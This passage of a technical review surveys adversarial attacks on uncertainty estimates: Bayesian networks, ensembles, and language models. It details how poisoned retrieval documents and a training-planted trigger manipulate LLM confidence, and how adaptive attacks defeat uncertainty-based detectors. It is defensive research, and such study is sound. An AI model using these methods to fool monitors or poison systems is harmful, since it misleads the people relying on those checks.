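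In one configuration, IKL-AT, one of the strongest existing methods, classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. When it rejected the images it was least confident about to keep the error rate on the rest at 5%, it could answer only 23% of them. Two other strong methods answered 26% and 18%. If IKL-AT had been less confident in every wrong answer than in every right one, it could have answered almost 60% at the same error rate.

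IKL-AT's uncertainty was still informative on average. Sournac and colleagues score each method by the share of inputs that it accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. IKL-AT scored 12.3% under attack. Ranking its answers at random would have given 22.3%, and ranking them perfectly would have given 10.0%. A strict threshold failed anyway because a few of the most confident answers were wrong.

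Gains in robust accuracy did not reliably improve this score. Averaged over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT was more accurate than the basic method (69.9% against 68.1%) but scored slightly worse (8.00% against 7.85%). Sournac and colleagues propose training the network to keep both its prediction and the amount of evidence it outputs stable under attack. Their method scored 6.5% and averaged 71.8% accuracy, both better than the existing methods.

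The method uses a single network, so the gain does not come from a posterior over weights. AutoAttack searches for inputs that the network mislabels, whereas an attacker who knows the threshold would search for mislabeled inputs whose uncertainty falls below it.

### Uncertainty in language models

One can estimate a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it in words, using its token probabilities, or sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Unlike predictions from networks sampled from a posterior, these answers all come from the same weights, so they may agree even if other plausible weights would give a different answer.

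These measures can miss errors even without an attacker. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) identifies a "confidently wrong" regime, in which models give false answers with low entropy. Adding a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct generally helped.

Ordinary attacks on the wording of a question can make answers wrong without much reducing the model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, compared results on film-review sentences with results on versions that earlier researchers had altered to cause errors. The alterations reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by 5% at most, so a confidence threshold would have given little warning.

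They also designed attacks that lower confidence by swapping in synonyms or adding typing errors. One such attack lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence on 47% of questions, by an average of 12 points, and changed a quarter of the answers that had been right. An attacker could use this to force refusals. Some of their other attacks delete words at random, which may make a question ambiguous, and lower confidence would then be appropriate. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), an earlier paper on the same threat, reports that a hidden trigger planted during training greatly raises a model's uncertainty without changing its answer.

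Tramèr's proof also covers attacks of this kind, because it needs only a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of changed words. A detector that is robust to four changed words can be turned into a slow classifier that is robust to two.

Many systems retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, so an attacker can also influence the model by planting documents. *When Context Bites* (2026) found that poisoned documents made a model more confident than clean ones did, and made its sampled answers more alike, because they all converged on the attacker's answer. A check that accepts an answer when the samples agree would therefore favour the attacker.

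*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about construction regulations. Poisoned documents cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly asserted answers by only 4.3 points. On the targeted questions, only 12% of the 134 poisoned answers with a self-rating of 5 were correct. The sample is small, but the result has a plausible explanation. A separate model checked the answers by measuring how well the cited documents supported them, and the planted documents supported the wrong answers well.

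*MisleadQA* (2026) rules out simple ignorance as the cause, since it uses only questions that each model answers correctly without any documents. False context led six models to the planted wrong answer 75% of the time. When the context was true but did not apply to the question, they chose the wrong answer it suggested 29% of the time and abstained only 12% of the time.

Filtering out suspicious documents can also remove legitimate ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested an existing filter, TrustRAG, on a set of general-knowledge questions. Under one attack, TrustRAG missed no poisoned documents, but its false positive rate was 54.5%, compared with 20.5% without an attack.

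The most favourable evidence comes from *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), which studies an attacker who alters questions on their way to the model. Classifiers that used only the model's uncertainty scores ranked a random attacked question as more suspicious than a random clean one 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the attack. But each classifier had learned from examples of the attack it had to recognise, and a single classifier for all three attacks did worse. The dropout detector also did well until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against it.

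## Attacks on Bayesian neural networks

Early experiments suggested that Bayesian averaging made image classifiers much harder to attack. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code behind several of these results. In their own tests, BNNs misclassified attacked images about as often as ordinary networks.

### Evidence for robustness

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST with HMC and variational inference, then attacked 500 test images. Their attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 and averaged the gradient over 250 posterior draws. As a control, they added random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 0.1. The table gives the accuracy on the attacked and noisy images.

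| Dataset and method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues attributed the weak effect of FGSM and PGD to input gradients that cancel across posterior draws. They also compared more than 1,000 networks of different designs. The more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust to FGSM, whereas the more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust.

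Bortolussi and colleagues later attacked networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units and included an ordinary network for comparison. They used 50 draws and limited the change to each pixel to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without attack | Images on which PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary training | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% |
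| MNIST | HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary training | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| FashionMNIST | Variational inference | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 82.8% | 63.9% |

They also tried ZOO, an attack that does not need the model's gradients because it estimates them from how the loss changes on slightly different inputs. ZOO was also less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks. This only partly addresses the concern about gradient masking, because ZOO also fails if the loss is so flat that small changes to the input do not measurably change it.

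Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported an even larger gap on photographs of German traffic signs. PGD with a limit of 0.1 per pixel reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.4%, while six BNNs kept between 73% and 79%. However, Pang and colleagues computed the altered images only against the ordinary network, then tested the BNNs on the same images. A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, might also have classified many of these images correctly.

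Smith and Gal argued for detecting attacks with dropout. They also explained why an earlier detector, which used the variance of the predicted probabilities, had worked fairly well. Replacing ln p with its approximation p − 1 in the formula for epistemic uncertainty gives the variance of each label's probability across the draws, summed over the labels. For two draws that give "cat" probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, this sum is 0.08 nats, or 0.115 bits, while the exact epistemic uncertainty is 0.119 bits. The approximation is worse when the draws disagree confidently. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.69 bits instead of 0.92.

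Smith and Gal tested ways to detect attacked images, using photographs of cats and dogs and a dropout version of ResNet-50, a large image classifier. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty in particular could help.

### Signs that the attacks were too weak

The results of Carbone and colleagues already gave reason to doubt the strength of their PGD attack. On MNIST, random noise within the allowed limit reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, so its robust accuracy on those images could not be above 85.0%, although PGD had left it at 97.0%. For variational inference on FashionMNIST, accuracy was 74.4% under noise and 91.6% under PGD. PGD was also a slightly or much weaker attack than FGSM in three of the four rows of results, even though PGD takes 15 steps and FGSM only one.

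Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm to find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks had missed. Wicker and Laurenti also co-wrote the 2020 paper. The algorithm starts with a set of random changes to an image, keeps those that raise the loss most, and combines and mutates them over many generations. Under the same limits that Bortolussi and colleagues used, it succeeded on up to 40% of the images that gradient-based attacks had left correctly classified.

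Yuan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and attacked the imitation. For HMC on MNIST, the resulting images fooled the BNN considerably more often than those from PGD, even though the attack did not query the BNN during the search. PGD on the BNN's own gradients therefore missed adversarial examples that could be found with another network's gradients. ZOO did no better than PGD here, as expected if the loss was nearly flat.

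Yuan and colleagues note that the HMC networks were still considerably more robust under these attacks than ordinary networks are usually reported to be. Their PGD attack took only five steps, so the genetic algorithm may have outperformed it partly because the baseline was weak.

### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the claims of Smith and Gal, of Carbone and colleagues, and of another group that had proposed a regularised BNN. All of it applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Standard attack software expects raw outputs and applies softmax itself, but a BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already gone through softmax.

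With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% for the true label into e/(e + 9), or 23%, and gives each of the other labels 8.5%. Suppose an attack lowers the true label's probability from 50% to 1% and raises one other label's from 50% to 99%. The correct loss rises by 3.9, but the loss after a second softmax rises by only about 0.5. Feng and colleagues conclude that this weakens the attack. The second softmax probably mattered less than some of the other errors, because FGSM and PGD with a per-pixel limit use only the sign of the gradient. With two classes, as in the task with cats and dogs, a second softmax never reverses that sign.

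Very large raw outputs can eliminate the gradient. If the true label's raw output exceeds all the others by 200, the other labels have probabilities of at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers common in deep learning cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds these probabilities to zero and the gradient becomes exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to move the image, and the test counts it as robust. Feng and colleagues found that this happened for a large fraction of the samples in Carbone and colleagues' code. They divided the raw outputs by 100 while computing the attack, which reduces a gap of 200 to 2, and then tested the attacked images on the original network.

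The attack in the same code followed the average of the draws' gradients. This is the weaker attack because it also gives weight to draws that are already fooled. Rounding weakens it further by setting the contribution of the most confidently correct draws to exactly zero.

In Smith and Gal's code, a different error leaked information about which images had been attacked. Their network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals. During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but during testing it should use fixed values stored from training. The code left it in training mode during testing and processed clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches. Each prediction could then depend on the other images in its batch, which were all of the same kind. A detector given a single image would not have this information.

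Smith and Gal also wanted the detector to accept images with harmless random noise. Their images had brightness values from 0 to 255, but the code clipped the noisy ones to between 0 and 1. Nearly every pixel became 0 or 1, so the noisy images looked much alike and the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them. The detector accepted them easily, which inflated its overall score.

After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest. Rejecting images by epistemic uncertainty worked no better than rejecting them by total uncertainty. They also built a stronger attack that first made the network misclassify images with dropout off, then reduced its uncertainty with dropout on. This attack cut the dropout network's accuracy to 2% with changes of up to 10/255 per pixel.

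For the regularised BNN, the code computed each attack step from one randomly chosen draw. It also set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, when the full brightness range is only 1. Every step therefore moved each pixel to one end of its allowed range, and PGD could not make fine adjustments. Correcting the attack reduced robust accuracy on MNIST from 11.4% to 4.2% at a limit of 0.16, and from 3.6% to 0.04% at a limit of 0.3.

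Feng and colleagues recommend several checks that would have exposed such problems: monitoring the gradients during the attack, attacking a few fixed draws, and raising the limit on pixel changes to see whether the model eventually fails. The last check works because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so if accuracy stays high at that limit, the attack must be faulty.

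### Robust accuracy after the corrections

The table compares the results Carbone and colleagues reported for MNIST with those of the corrected attacks.

| Method | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections account for only part of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19%. Feng and colleagues also allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the customary limit for MNIST, and used 40 steps of PGD, whereas Carbone and colleagues had allowed 0.1 and used 15 steps. The corrected result shows that these networks are not robust at the customary limit, but does not give their robust accuracy at 0.1. The genetic algorithm of Yuan and colleagues is more direct evidence that PGD had overstated robustness at 0.1.

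Feng and colleagues separately compared BNNs with ordinary networks at a range of smaller limits and found no marked advantage for BNNs. Robust accuracy at those limits varied substantially with the random seed and training settings, so a gap between one BNN and one ordinary network, as in Bortolussi and colleagues' comparison, could have little to do with Bayesian averaging. Bortolussi and colleagues also base their attacks on the average of the draws' gradients, so their 86.4% may be too high for the reasons above.

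Feng and colleagues found the same two errors, the double softmax and the averaged gradients, in the code of a 2021 paper on certified robustness by Wicker and colleagues. That code had produced a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on FashionMNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Feng and colleagues estimate that a correct attack would reduce this to about 6%.

### Four inference methods under attack

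Feng and colleagues also trained new BNNs with HMC, dropout, ordinary variational inference, and function-space variational inference, which approximates a distribution over the functions the network can compute rather than only over its weights. Their PGD attack took 40 steps, each following the gradient of the loss on a prediction averaged over ten draws. The final predictions averaged 100 draws. The table gives robust accuracy for a small convolutional network at the customary perturbation limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for FashionMNIST.

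| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.57% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.52% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Variational inference | 2.6% | 0.64% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9% | 0.60% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary training | 37.2% | 1.10% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

On MNIST, PGD left the HMC network with 0.57% accuracy and the ordinary network with 1.10%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. All the BNNs scored slightly below the ordinary network on both datasets, though the differences are too small to matter in practice.

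A weak attack can make a Bayesian method look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and a perturbation limit of 8/255, function-space variational inference had 43.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 24.0% for ordinary training. Under PGD, a stronger attack, the accuracies were 5.2% and 4.7%.

Sampling the posterior more accurately does not obviously help either. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Blaas (2021) compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas found no difference in robustness, the first negative evidence about BNNs.

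However, these comparisons provide little evidence about exact posteriors for large networks. The HMC network of Feng and colleagues had only about 100,000 parameters, since larger ones would require a supercomputer. Carbone and colleagues had used HMC on a network with about 1.8 million parameters, but HMC draws approach the exact posterior only if the sampler runs for long enough. Their draws may have approximated it poorly, in which case their results provide little evidence either.

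Feng and colleagues dispute that the theory of vanishing gradients in infinitely wide BNNs explains the robustness reported for finite ones, but they do not dispute the theory itself. The theory is compatible with the successful attacks because a finite change to an image can alter the prediction even when the average gradient at the original image is zero.

### Attacks on detection

To test whether uncertainty could still reveal the attacks, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images, measured accuracy on the rest, and repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. The mean of these accuracies is the average selective accuracy.

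A model that gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong has 50% accuracy on an equal mixture of the two if it rejects nothing. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the mixture is gone. The worst possible detector rejects the clean images first, and accuracy falls to zero. Random rejection keeps accuracy at 50% throughout, so 50 is the score for chance.

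Feng and colleagues give 87.5 and 12.5 as the best and worst possible scores, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly up to a rejection rate of 50%. But a perfect detector that rejects a share r has an accuracy of 0.5/(1 − r) on the remaining images. Averaging this curve gives a best score of about 84.7 and a worst of 15.3.

They used an attack called PGD+, which takes 40 steps to make the model wrong and another 40 to make it less uncertain, while staying within the original limit. They also tested whether BNNs could detect unfamiliar images, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits. In that test, the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the model less uncertain about them. The table gives the small convolutional network's average selective accuracy in both tests, labelled by training dataset.

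| Method | Attacked images, MNIST | Attacked images, FashionMNIST | Unfamiliar images, MNIST | Unfamiliar images, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| Dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Variational inference | 20.3 | 24.9 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 |

On attacked MNIST images, HMC scored 60 and was the only method to stay above chance, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which images had been attacked. The other methods fell to between 17 and 28. On FashionMNIST, HMC's score fell to 41, which is worse than rejecting images at random. The table does not include an ordinary network, which can also reject inputs by the entropy of its predictions, so it does not show how much of HMC's lead is specific to Bayesian models.

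An attack can evade detection without targeting uncertainty directly. Ordinary PGD reduced the scores of the three approximate methods on MNIST to between 24 and 39, because it keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, which makes the model confident in the wrong answer. FGSM left scores between 75 and 89, so a detector tested only on FGSM would have looked effective.

Under attack, the methods do just as poorly at detecting unfamiliar images. Without an attack, all four scored about 84 on MNIST, close to the best possible. After the attack, function-space variational inference got the lowest possible score, meaning it rejected almost all the familiar digits before any clothing.

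### Steering the whole predictive distribution

An attacker may want a particular prediction or level of uncertainty, rather than just a wrong label. Arce and colleagues developed one attack that moves an average computed from the posterior predictive, such as an expected profit, towards a chosen value. Another moves the entire posterior predictive towards a distribution the attacker has specified, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Both need only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so they also apply to regression.

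In one example, a winery reports chemical measurements to an agency that uses a small BNN to predict wine quality. Arce and colleagues sampled the network's posterior with a self-tuning version of HMC. With the true measurements, the winery's expected profit was about 1.4. Altering the measurements by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 raised it to the winery's target of 3. When the attack targeted the whole predictive distribution and could move the measurements by 0.7, the predicted probability that quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. Good posterior sampling was feasible because the network had only three hidden units, but it did not prevent the attack.

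Uncertainty is harder to change when it comes mostly from noise in the data. In a linear regression with about 700 training points and two independent inputs, Arce and colleagues could not raise the predictive variance much, because the model had little epistemic uncertainty to exploit. The attack succeeded when the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98. With such correlated inputs, the training data contain little information about what happens when one input changes without the other, and the attacker can move the test input in that direction.

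They also attacked a BNN trained on MNIST by variational inference. Its predictions normally had low entropy on digits and high entropy on images of letters. Changing the digit images by a Euclidean norm of 0.5 raised the entropy so much that it hardly distinguished digits from letters. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of that size is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.018. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but a change of 0.5 also nearly removed the difference. An attacker could use the first attack to make a system reject valid inputs and the second to make it accept meaningless ones.

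Such attacks do not always require full knowledge of the model. In the wine example, an attacker who had the training data but did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the data typically missed the target profit of 3 by 0.73. The typical miss was 0.43 for an attacker who knew only the seven most predictive of the 11 measurements, and 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least predictive. Hiding the model offers little protection if an attacker can obtain similar data and train a substitute.

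## Ensemble defences under attack

Posterior draws may protect so little because networks fitted to the same data share too many weaknesses. A designer can test this directly by training the members of an ensemble to differ from each other.

### How an ensemble differs from a posterior

A deep ensemble averages its members' predictions, just as a BNN averages the predictions of networks drawn from its posterior, so the mathematics of averaging and the concentration theorems apply to both.

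Unlike posterior sampling, which draws networks in proportion to how well the prior and the data support them, an ensemble contains networks in proportion to how often training ends at them. If half of all training runs end at one peak of the posterior, that peak gets half the weight in a large ensemble, even if it holds only a tenth of the posterior probability.

Given the data, posterior draws are independent of each other, so the prior and the data determine how much they disagree. Ensemble members can instead train together with a penalty for resembling each other, which makes each member's weights depend on the others'. Independent draws from a posterior over one network's weights cannot reproduce this dependence. If averaging needs more disagreement than a posterior supplies, training with such a penalty is the obvious way to get it.

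### Why one perturbation fools many networks

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one the attacker used to compute it. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, attacked one ensemble of five networks and tested the altered images on another ensemble of the same design. Changes of up to 0.03 per pixel cut the second ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.9% to 8.6%, although the attack had not used that ensemble's weights.

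*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) follows earlier work in attributing transfer to "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people, and which small changes to the input can reverse. Suppose images have 3,072 input values, and a faint fixed pattern raises or lowers each value by 0.01 in photographs of cats and does the reverse in photographs of dogs. Each value also varies independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A network that adds up the values, with signs matched to the pattern, gets a signal of 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 31 against noise of 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 11, so it is right 99.7% of the time.

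An attacker who shifts each value by 0.02 turns the cat pattern into the dog pattern. Every network that relies on the pattern then makes the same mistake, whatever its random starting point, so averaging the networks' predictions does not help.

Kariyappa and Qureshi describe transfer geometrically. The directions in which an attacker can fool a network span a subspace of the input space, and an attack on an ensemble has to lie where several members' subspaces overlap. The more dimensions each subspace has, the more likely the subspaces are to overlap.

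### Training members to fail on different inputs

Four well-known defences try to reduce this overlap, and each penalises a different kind of similarity.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). Accurate ensemble members have to agree on the true label, so ADP rewards disagreement about the wrong labels. It forms a vector of the probabilities each member gives to the wrong labels, scales each vector to length 1, and measures disagreement by the squared volume the vectors span. For two members this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

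If the true label is "cat" and one member gives "dog" 0.09 and "frog" 0.01 while the other gives them 0.01 and 0.09, the diversity is 0.95. If both give "dog" 0.09 and "frog" 0.01, it is zero. Pang and colleagues proved that rewarding this diversity has no effect on its own, because training can push all the wrong labels' probabilities to zero without changing the angles between the members' wrong-label predictions. They therefore also reward entropy in the average prediction. Neither term depends on attacked images or gradients, so it is unclear why the members should develop different weaknesses.

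Kariyappa and Qureshi penalise aligned gradients instead. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cosine between the loss gradients of members a and b)

where the sum runs over all pairs of members. Two members can have opposite gradients, with a cosine of −1, but five cannot all oppose each other, and their average cosine cannot fall below −1/4. GAL raised accuracy under the strongest of the transfer attacks described above from 8.6% to 50.0%, and lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only attackers who cannot see the target's weights.

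A gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so two ensemble members with different gradients there may still share a weakness a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) penalises each pair of members for both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness. In a smooth network the gradient changes slowly, so gradients that are misaligned at the original image stay misaligned farther from it.

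DVERGE works on the features themselves:

1. Take a training image of a dog and one of a cat.
2. Alter the dog by up to 0.05 or 0.07 per pixel until a hidden layer of member A responds to it much as it does to the cat. People still see a dog, but A tends to label it "cat".
3. Train the other members to label the altered image "dog".
4. Repeat this for every member in turn.

The other members then have to rely on patterns that this change does not reverse. In a DVERGE ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP and more than 80% between two of the three GAL members. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a DVERGE ensemble is still not very robust to an attacker who knows its weights.

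### Combining weak defences

In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations:

- **Feature squeezing** compares a network's predictions for the original image, a version with fewer brightness levels and a smoothed version. It rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.
- **Specialists** are networks that each cover only some of the classes. They vote alongside one network that covers all of them.
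- **Three detectors** reject an image if any one of them does. One is the density-based detector of Feinman and colleagues.

He and colleagues designed an attack for each combination and fooled all of them. The table gives the average Euclidean change their attacks needed.

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest component | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
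| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a smaller change against both squeezing methods together than against one of them alone. This is probably because the search does not always find the smallest change, so all these figures may overstate the protection.

The third combination added so little because adversarial examples transferred between detectors, even though the three detectors had separate inventors and use different methods. The density-based detector contributed almost nothing, since it missed 96% of the examples built to evade one of the other two detectors and 92% of those built to evade the other.

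### Stronger attacks on diverse ensembles

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including three ensembles. The first is ADP. The second is based on error-correcting codes, and each member learns a different division of the classes into two groups. The third, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers with different precision. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

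| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48% at a limit of 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

The ADP result depended on stopping the attack too early. The original test used ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it the same way. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps brought it to 10%, and running the attack three times from different starting points brought it to 7%. A different attack starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack left no image correctly classified.

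The published results for the ADP ensemble already contained one warning sign. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a network with state-of-the-art adversarial training (30.4% against 27.8%), and the original paper did not comment on this.

The implementation of the ensemble with error-correcting codes passed each member's output through a chain of functions that included two logarithms, which made the gradients unstable. The ensemble also kept almost 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which showed that the attack was faulty. Running 100 steps of PGD on the members' averaged probabilities was enough to break EMPIR.

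ADP's failure is stronger evidence about averaging than the other two. Its members had no unusual components that would mask gradients, and its designers had trained them to disagree. For every test image, the attack still found a change of at most 0.01 per pixel that made the averaged prediction wrong. A posterior not trained for diversity is unlikely to do better.

### Choosing a member at random

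In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues reported the most promising results for ensembles that choose one member at random for each query. They first trained a network on its own adversarial examples, then trained a second on the adversarial examples of the first. On CIFAR-10, the random mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Under another strong attack, by Carlini and Wagner, the accuracies were 0.53 and 0.35.

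This PGD attack increased the members' average loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this is the wrong goal, because a change to the input can raise the average loss without fooling any member. Suppose two linear classifiers have outputs 0.9 − x₁ and 0.9 − x₂, a positive output is correct, and the attacker can move the input (0, 0) by a Euclidean distance of 1.

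| Altered input | Outputs | Members fooled | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.10 and 0.90 | 1 of 2 | 0.54 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.19 and 0.19 | none | 0.60 |

If a random ensemble chooses between two equally likely members, each fooled by moving the input along a different axis, an attack that maximises their average loss moves diagonally and fails, although moving along either axis would succeed half the time. If the members' gradients are exactly opposite, they can cancel and leave PGD with no direction to follow. Training methods such as GAL push gradients apart, so they can make a random ensemble look robust without improving its robustness.

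Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, counts the members it has fooled. At each step it goes through the members in turn, estimates each one's nearest decision boundary and tries a move towards it. It keeps the move only if the expected accuracy of a randomly chosen member does not rise. The table compares the two attacks on two-network ensembles trained by Pinot and colleagues' method.

| Dataset and network | Per-pixel limit | Single network, adversarial training | Random choice, PGD | Random choice, ARC |
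|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 8/255 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Every random ensemble did worse than the single network under the ARC attack. Adding random restarts to PGD did not reveal this weakness, because the restarts only helped PGD maximise the wrong quantity.

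The system used the first network about 90% of the time. If the second network failed on every attacked image, the ResNet-20 ensemble on CIFAR-10 would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 45.7% = 41.1% under attack, close to the 40.7% measured under ARC. The second network therefore contributed almost nothing. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best policy was to use the first network every time.

They also tested random choice among three DVERGE members. Each member correctly classified about 87% of the images that PGD had altered to fool another member. If no change could fool more than one of the three, random choice would be about two thirds accurate. PGD reduced accuracy to 43.4% and ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so ARC must have fooled at least two members on most images.

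Low transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members is weak evidence of robustness. A transfer test measures whether a change computed to fool one member also fools another, but an attacker who knows all the members can search for a change that fools them all at once.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that builds an ensemble inside a single network. The defence stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, then reads a separate prediction from each of several hidden layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still respond mostly as they do to a dog.

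Averaging an ensemble's raw outputs can give the wrong answer if an attack distorts one member's outputs enough. Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" the raw outputs (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10). The averages are 1.3 and 3.3, so the third predictor outweighs the other two and the answer is "dog". Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each predictor's highest output, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across predictors, which changes nothing in this example. Finally, it takes the median for each class, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the answer is "cat".

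"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. These results would have put an ensemble of ordinarily trained predictors level with the best adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that both CrossMax and the random noise masked the gradients. They trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. Each row of the table after PGD adds to the attack in the row above.

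| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replace CrossMax by a plain average while computing the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over many samples of the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the three additions to PGD, computing the attack on a plain average lowered accuracy the most on both datasets. Attacks computed this way mostly transferred to CrossMax, so CrossMax had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported that CrossMax made an ensemble of ten separately trained networks 17 times as accurate under attack as plain averaging did. They measured this with two of the attacks in AutoAttack, so the same difficulty in finding adversarial examples may have inflated the result.

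In the first version of the evaluation, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

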